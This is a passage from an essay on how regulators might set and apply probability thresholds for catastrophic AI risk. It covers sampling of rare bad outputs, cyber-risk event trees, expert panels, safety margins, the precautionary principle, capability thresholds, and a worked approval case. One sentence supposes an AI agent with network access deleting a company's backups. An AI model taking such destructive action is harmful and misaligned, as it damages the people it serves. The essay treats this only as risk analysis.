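Other researchers have made sampling more efficient. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift computing effort to the half-finished answers that look most likely to end badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes splitting a rare output into a series of less rare stages and multiplying their probabilities, much as in an event tree. These methods may make it possible to measure rates of one in a million with a reasonable amount of computing,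 at least for behaviour that a program can recognise.

### From a bad output to a catastrophe

A measured rate of bad outputs gives the probability of one branch of the event tree. Suppose a model gives useful instructions for a weapon in response to one in every million requests for them, and it gets 10 million such requests a year. Ten people then receive instructions each year. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going on to cause a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the yearly risk is 1 in a million. A regulator who doesn't know which chance is right is uncertain about the risk by a factor of 1,000, even if testers know the rate of bad outputs exactly.

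The number of bad outputs also depends on how determined people are. A query that works 1 time in 1,000 looks safe in a short test, but somebody who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of success and can post the answer online. In other cases, a single output may do serious damage, such as when an AI agent with access to a company's network deletes its backups. A group could also do harm by asking many innocent-looking questions and combining the answers, none of which a test would count as bad.

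### Turning benchmark scores into estimates of harm

SaferAI has built the most detailed public event trees for AI misuse. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they calculate an expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They get the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of the attack's steps, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it.

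They first use incident reports, case studies and expert review to estimate these factors for a world without useful AI. They then estimate how AI changes each factor, using two benchmarks of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a ransomware gang is to complete a given step with an AI system that can solve Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty.

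Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited did this for ransomware attacks on small businesses. The model has ten factors and each benchmark supplied five levels of difficulty, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. A computer turned the ranges into probability distributions and sampled from them many times, using a single expert's estimates for all the factors in each run. This preserves any tendency of an expert to estimate consistently high or low, which the random mixing in Bates's simulation removed.

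The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more about quantities when the tasks were harder. The resulting distribution of total losses was so skewed that its mean was above its upper quartile, which happens in a log-normal distribution only if the error factor is above about 9. The experts' stated confidence was also an unreliable guide. An expert who disagrees with the rest of a panel should normally give a wider range, but the correlation between disagreement and width of range varied from 0.8 for one expert to 0.08 for another.

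For the other eight attacks, the team used a language model playing five different experts. In the ransomware case, where a comparison was possible, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk from AI sometimes differed more than tenfold between the simulated and human experts. In two scenarios, the language model's answers implied that the AI of October 2025 reduced the expected loss, partly because its ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the high values and lowered the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

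In the comments on SaferAI's post, one reader argued that asking experts directly for the total damage would be better. If an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will attempt it and defenders will spend more to stop it, but a model that multiplies fixed factors leaves out both reactions. He also thought that agreement on narrow questions could hide disagreement about how to combine them. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited three older studies in which splitting a question into parts improved the answers. It accepted that treating the factors as independent is a limitation, and said it had not yet compared the two approaches.

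The risk of cyberattacks is comparatively easy to estimate because there are decades of incidents to learn from. There is no comparable database for biological attacks, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Even in cybersecurity, records become scarcer as attacks become more severe. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as a blackout of about 100 million people for a week, which would be 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

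GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts directly for the probability that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to help build such worms was widely available. GovAI stresses that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

SaferAI hopes to ask both kinds of question in future and use the direct answers to correct its trees. A regulator could do the same with a single panel. If the experts' probabilities for the steps multiply to 0.0012% but their direct estimate of the total is 0.1%, at least one answer is badly wrong, and the regulator can ask them which step they doubt or which path the tree leaves out.

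## Setting and applying a threshold when the estimates are too coarse

Event trees and tests can narrow an estimate, but its range will often still include the limit. The regulator has to decide anyway, because leaving an application unanswered has the same effect as refusing it.

### Safety margins

She can refuse every case in the undecided range, which turns a limit of 1% with an error factor of 10 into a working limit of 0.1%. Alternatively, she can require the top of each estimate's 90% range to be under 1%. This rewards developers who bring better evidence, because an estimate of 0.4% with an error factor of 2 would pass, although the 0.1% limit would rule it out. But it also rewards developers who merely claim to be precise, so someone other than the developer should choose the error factor.

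A safety margin can reject systems whose true risk is well below the limit. With an error factor of 10, a system whose true risk is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has an even chance of passing, because half of all estimates of its risk will be above the 0.1% cutoff. A system needs a true risk of 0.01%, a hundredth of the limit, to have a 95% chance of passing. With an error factor of 2, a true risk of 0.25% gives the same 95% chance.

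A margin also gives developers more reason to produce low estimates. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung worry that companies will use the uncertainty in the method to get the results they want. They suggest using outside assessors or giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much an AI system helps with coming up with the idea for a weapon, and others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the agent. No single assessor would then determine the overall estimate. But each assessor has to estimate a step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, which is harder for someone who has not studied those steps.

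A regulator does not have to refuse a system whose estimate falls inside the margin. Koessler and colleagues propose that such an estimate could oblige the company to notify its board or the regulator, who might have a veto, or to run more tests. Experts seem to like this approach. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The proposal that companies should scrutinise a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold averaged 1.49, one of the highest scores, while having a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks averaged −0.67, one of the lowest. But further scrutiny only helps if it can narrow the range of the estimate. Otherwise, it delays the regulator's decision by a few months without making it easier.

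### Treating probabilities that look alike as the largest of them

The precautionary rule in Morris's post is stricter. A regulator whose panel cannot tell 0.000001% from 0.001% should act as if the risk were 0.001%, because the risk could be that high.

This is in effect a safety margin of 1,000, and the regulator must apply it only once. If the panel also cannot tell 0.001% from 1%, applying the rule again raises the estimate to 1%, and a third application raises it past 100%. Repeating the rule enough times would make any probability above zero count as a certainty.

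The post cites the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019) in support, but the paper does not make this argument. It examines whether a precautionary rule can be consistent if it allows some trade-offs, as most defenders of precaution do. In one of its examples, many people who know of warnings about AI catastrophe still support AI research because they expect it to reduce traffic deaths and improve medical diagnosis. A rule that permits this must disregard some catastrophic risk, or else the tiniest increase would outweigh any benefit. It can disregard either small differences in risk or risks below a fixed limit, but Stefánsson proves that both options create problems.

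Suppose a regulator disregards differences in risk of less than 0.1 percentage points. Each new version of an AI system adds 0.01 points to the risk of catastrophe and brings large benefits, so she prefers every version to the one before. After twenty versions the risk has risen by 0.2 points, which she does count, so she prefers the original system to the twentieth version. Her preferences are circular, so whichever version she picks, she prefers another. This violates transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z.

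A regulator can end up in this position without choosing it if her panel's estimates are coarse. If the panel cannot detect an increase of 0.01 points, each version will look as safe as the last.

Giving up numerical probabilities does not solve the problem, because the proof uses only judgements that one outcome is more likely than another. An earlier version, by Martin Peterson, assumed that some benefit exactly balances some increase in risk. The philosopher Daniel Steel objected that nobody could identify the exact balance with only rough categories such as "good" and "catastrophic". Stefánsson therefore assumes only that some benefit at least makes up for some increase in risk. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, a later paper, weakens the assumptions further and still reaches a contradiction.

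A fixed limit avoids the circularity, but a regulator can then approve every part of a plan and reject the whole. In Stefánsson's example, the risk from each chemical used in farming may fall below the limit while their combined risk exceeds it, even if the chemicals do not interact. To avoid this conflict, the regulator would have to stop judging each chemical when a farmer applies to use it and instead consider at once every chemical that anyone will ever ask about, which is impossible.

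A shared yearly budget for AI systems keeps the total under control, but it makes the order of applications matter. A system that would have passed in January may fail in November because others have used up the budget. That seems tolerable for developers whose systems closely resemble existing ones, but harsh for whoever has the safest product in November, so a regulator might prefer to review applications in batches.

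None of this refutes precaution. Stefánsson accepts that its defenders may reject his conditions, or refuse to trade catastrophic risk for ordinary benefits at all, though he finds that refusal too implausible to discuss seriously.

The practical objection to treating similar-looking probabilities as if they all equaled the largest of them is that, if Pinsent is right, people mostly overstate tiny probabilities already. If a forecaster believes 0.000001% but writes 0.001%, the answer is already 1,000 times too high. The rule multiplies it by another 1,000, so the regulator gets 1%, a million times what the forecaster believed.

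If the rule were applied everywhere, it would forbid almost anything, including both taking an action and not taking it. Stefánsson discusses reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to limit global warming, which could make a climate catastrophe less likely but some unforeseen disaster more likely. If a panel cannot distinguish either risk from an intolerable one, the rule forbids both reflecting sunlight and not doing so.

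How much of the rule to keep should depend on whether the estimate is likely to be too high or too low. The rule is least suitable for tiny probabilities that people give directly, which probably tend to be too high. It makes more sense for tiny probabilities that analysts calculate, because missing paths and mistakes in the argument usually make those too low.

### Deciding on capabilities instead

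Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mostly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A common risk threshold puts different risks on the same scale. A company that sets capability thresholds without any risk estimate has no such scale, and may unknowingly tolerate a hundred times more risk from hacking than from biological weapons.

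Analysts still need a risk estimate to set the capability threshold. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% yearly risk of a deadly attack, and the test measures what share of the steps in a harmless stand-in procedure untrained people complete with the system's help. Analysts estimate that the risk reaches 0.1% when people complete 50% of the steps, so they set the threshold there. They also estimate that the risk rises tenfold with every further 20 percentage points.

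If the estimate has an error factor of 10, the right threshold could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Testers can measure a score of 45% accurately and still not know whether the risk is tolerable. A regulator who wants a safety margin has to set the threshold at 30%. If the risk rises more steeply, at tenfold for every 5 points, the same error factor puts the right threshold between 45% and 55%. Capability thresholds therefore work best where a small gain in capability greatly increases the risk.

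Making the estimate in advance gives analysts more time and lets outsiders criticise the threshold before anyone knows which product it will delay. It also makes it harder for companies to decide afterwards that whatever risk they have found is acceptable. But a mistake in the threshold affects every system tested against it. The threshold can also go out of date as attackers and defences change, so Koessler and colleagues want companies to keep estimating the risk directly as a second check.

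They do not want the risk estimate to determine where the threshold is set either. A company might calculate that one of its thresholds allows too much risk, and leave it unchanged because the capability is very useful or because it has good reason to distrust the calculation. This is sensible when the estimate is poor, but it gives the company back much of the discretion that the threshold was supposed to remove.

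*Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that workshop participants found it hard to translate between risk and capability thresholds. Uncertainty about how to do this has led developers to set thresholds in different ways. Participants also warned against applying one standard to every domain, since cybercrime has a long history, unlike harm from autonomous AI. They pointed out that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it. Setting the threshold as a test score instead may hide that judgement even more.

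The Frontier Model Forum considers capability thresholds an effective compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. Compute thresholds, which limit the computing power used to train a model, are easier to measure but less informative about danger, while risk thresholds are more informative but harder to measure. The Forum also describes an alternative, which Meta adopted in its February 2025 framework, that starts from catastrophic outcomes and scenarios that could lead to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework of this kind, whose thresholds depend on how far a system would "uniquely enable" a scenario. This approach focuses on harm but still gives no probability. A system that doubled the chance of an attack might fall below the threshold because attackers could also have carried out the attack without it.

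Companies may be less keen than other experts to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, private-sector respondents were about neutral on the idea, averaging −0.08, while the others averaged 0.70. Respondents also showed little enthusiasm for numerical thresholds. When asked whether thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers, 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest neutral share for any statement.

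### Policies that do not depend on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible risks and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible", instead of relying on estimates of extinction risk. Monitoring disease outbreaks is an obvious candidate, since natural pandemics would justify it without any threat from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, arguing that a government that limits people's freedom must give them a justification they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one. They place the burden of proof on those who want the restrictions.

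Governments should adopt policies like outbreak monitoring whatever the AI risk is. The decision is harder for policies that are worth their cost only if the risk is high. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a pause in development would cost $1 trillion and remove 80% of the risk. The pause is worthwhile if the risk is above 1.25%. If one panel estimates the risk at 0.4% and another at 3%, a government that rejects both estimates must still decide whether to pause. If it adopts only policies that are worthwhile at negligible risk, it will never choose the pause, even if the true risk is 20%.

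Defenders of forecasting reply that "negligible" is itself an estimate, and a vague one. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, another judgement about the probability they consider too uncertain to use. A reader commenting on their essay argued similarly that if uncertainty is a reason to check that a policy helps when the risk is negligible, it is also a reason to check that the policy helps when the risk is high.

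Unreliable estimates are not evidence that a risk is low. A reading of 40 degrees on a broken thermometer doesn't show whether the patient has a fever. Narayanan and Kapoor give separate reasons to think the estimates are too high. For example, people who already worry about AI may be more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters. Those reasons support lowering the estimates, perhaps by a lot, but don't show by how much.

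Narayanan and Kapoor's rule for restrictions is nearly the opposite of the precautionary rule. When the evidence cannot separate a high probability from a low one, the precautionary rule is to act as if the probability is high, while Narayanan and Kapoor require advocates of restriction to prove that it is. Each rule is a choice about who should bear the harm from a mistake. There is reason to prefer the precautionary rule if one thinks a pause would be easy to reverse and a catastrophe would not, and reason to side with Narayanan and Kapoor if one expects emergency powers to outlast the emergency.

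Even unreliable estimates can help people work out what would change someone's mind. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that blacks out the US power grid for a day. She cannot consistently plan to raise her estimate above 1 in 10,000 after such an attack, because a 1% chance of a 1 in 10,000 risk already accounts for her entire original estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects the attack would hardly change her estimate if it happened. A government could agree with both people in advance on which events should trigger a review. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves see a role for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which researchers can check.

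### What companies and legislators have put in writing

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. They could define these thresholds by risk estimates, capabilities, safeguards or the setting in which people use the system, so no company had to name a probability.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind based the thresholds in their 2025 frameworks on capabilities. OpenAI referred to "meaningful" help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, Anthropic to the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and Google DeepMind to a "substantial" increase in the ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI put numbers on the harm it wants to prevent (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), but not on how likely that harm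 may be.

Jackson and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that phrases like "meaningful uplift" describe a real concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. One assessor could call a 20% increase in an amateur's chance of success meaningful, while another could require a tenfold increase. The verbal risk ratings in developers' system cards also lack these numbers.

Laws are not much more specific about probability. The EU's AI Act requires measures against the systemic risks of general-purpose models to take account of both severity and probability, but it sets no maximum probability. Its most precise threshold is 10²⁵ operations of training compute, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, developers define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities and may add risk estimates. They must also include a safety margin when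 they judge whether a risk is acceptable, but the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets numerical thresholds for the harm but none for its probability. A court could reasonably read "material" as 1% or as 1 in 10,000, and a developer who wants to comply has to guess which.

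### One case, from the limit to the decision

Suppose a regulator may approve an AI system only if she is at least 95% confident that its chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths within twelve months of release is below 1%. (This limit is invented, and very loose compared with those in other industries.)

She asks ten assessors who do not work for the developer. They answer separately, on forms that accept any probability down to 1 in 10 million and have a box for anything lower. Half answer in percentages and give 0.05%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 2%. The others answer in odds and give 1 in 10,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 250. The medians of the two groups are 0.3% and 0.1%, so the format may have changed the answers by a factor of three.

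The regulator chose the arithmetic mean as her pooling rule before she saw the answers. The mean is 0.38%. The median is 0.2%, and so is the mean without the assessor who said 2%. All three are below the limit, so the choice of rule does not matter much here.

The panel has also estimated 50 known probabilities in simulated worlds, and the mean of its estimates had an error factor of 6. Allowing for the wording raises this to about 6.5. The regulator uses 8, because skill in simulations may not carry over to AI. The 90% range for the risk is then 0.05% to 3%. If the errors are log-normal, there is a 22% chance that the risk is above 1%, so she cannot approve the system on this evidence.

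Analysts then build an event tree for cyberattacks on chemical plants, which they consider the likeliest route to so many deaths, and use the developer's test results for some of the steps. They get 0.05%, with an error factor of 5. If the tree is sound, the chance that the risk is above the limit is only about 0.1%. If it is badly wrong, the regulator falls back on the panel's 22%. She thinks there is a 10% chance of that, so the overall chance is

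0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 22% ≈ 2.3%

This is below 5%, so she is ready to approve.

Before the regulator signs, outside reviewers find a route the analysts missed, through a maintenance contractor, which adds 0.04%. The new total of 0.09% is still far below the limit. But analysts who missed one route may have missed others, so she now thinks there is a 30% chance that the tree is badly wrong. This raises the overall chance that the risk exceeds the limit to about 7%, and she has to refuse a general release. She refuses mainly because she trusts the tree less. If she still trusted it as much as before, the chance would be below 3%, even with the extra 0.04%.

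The risk averaged over her uncertainty is only about 0.36%. A regulator who compared that average with the limit would approve the release, so the delay results from demanding 95% confidence.

The developer offers to restrict the system to vetted customers at first. The assessors think this would remove about 80% of the risk. The regulator doesn't need the exact figure, because removing 30% would be enough to bring the chance of exceeding the limit below 5%. She approves the restricted release and publishes a record of the decision.

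| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | Below 1% for an event with 1,000 or more deaths within twelve months, with 95% confidence |
| Panel | Ten estimates from 0.01% to 2%; mean 0.38%; error factor 8 |
| Event tree | 0.09%; error factor 5; 30% chance that it is badly wrong |
| Chance that the risk is above the limit | About 7% for general release; below 5% if restriction removes at least 30% of the risk |
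| Decision | General release refused; release to vetted customers approved |
| What would change it | A second review that cuts the chance of a badly wrong tree to below 20% |
| Next review | In six months, or after any serious attack that used the system |

Another regulator who disagreed with the 30% could see from the record exactly how much that would matter. She could also see that the decision depends as much on a judgement about the analysts as on their calculations.

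The regulator could have had less luck with her evidence. An estimate is probably too coarse for its limit if:

- its 90% range includes the limit;
- asking in percentages and asking in odds put the median on opposite sides of the limit;
- the verdict changes with the pooling rule, or when one assessor drops out;
- the limit lies inside the lowest category of the scale, or below the smallest number that anyone on the panel ever uses;
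- nobody has tested the panel on events as rare as the limit;
- the calculated risk is far below the limit, but the chance of a mistake in the calculation is not small enough to ignore;
- a plausible change in the risk estimate would move a capability line across most of the test.
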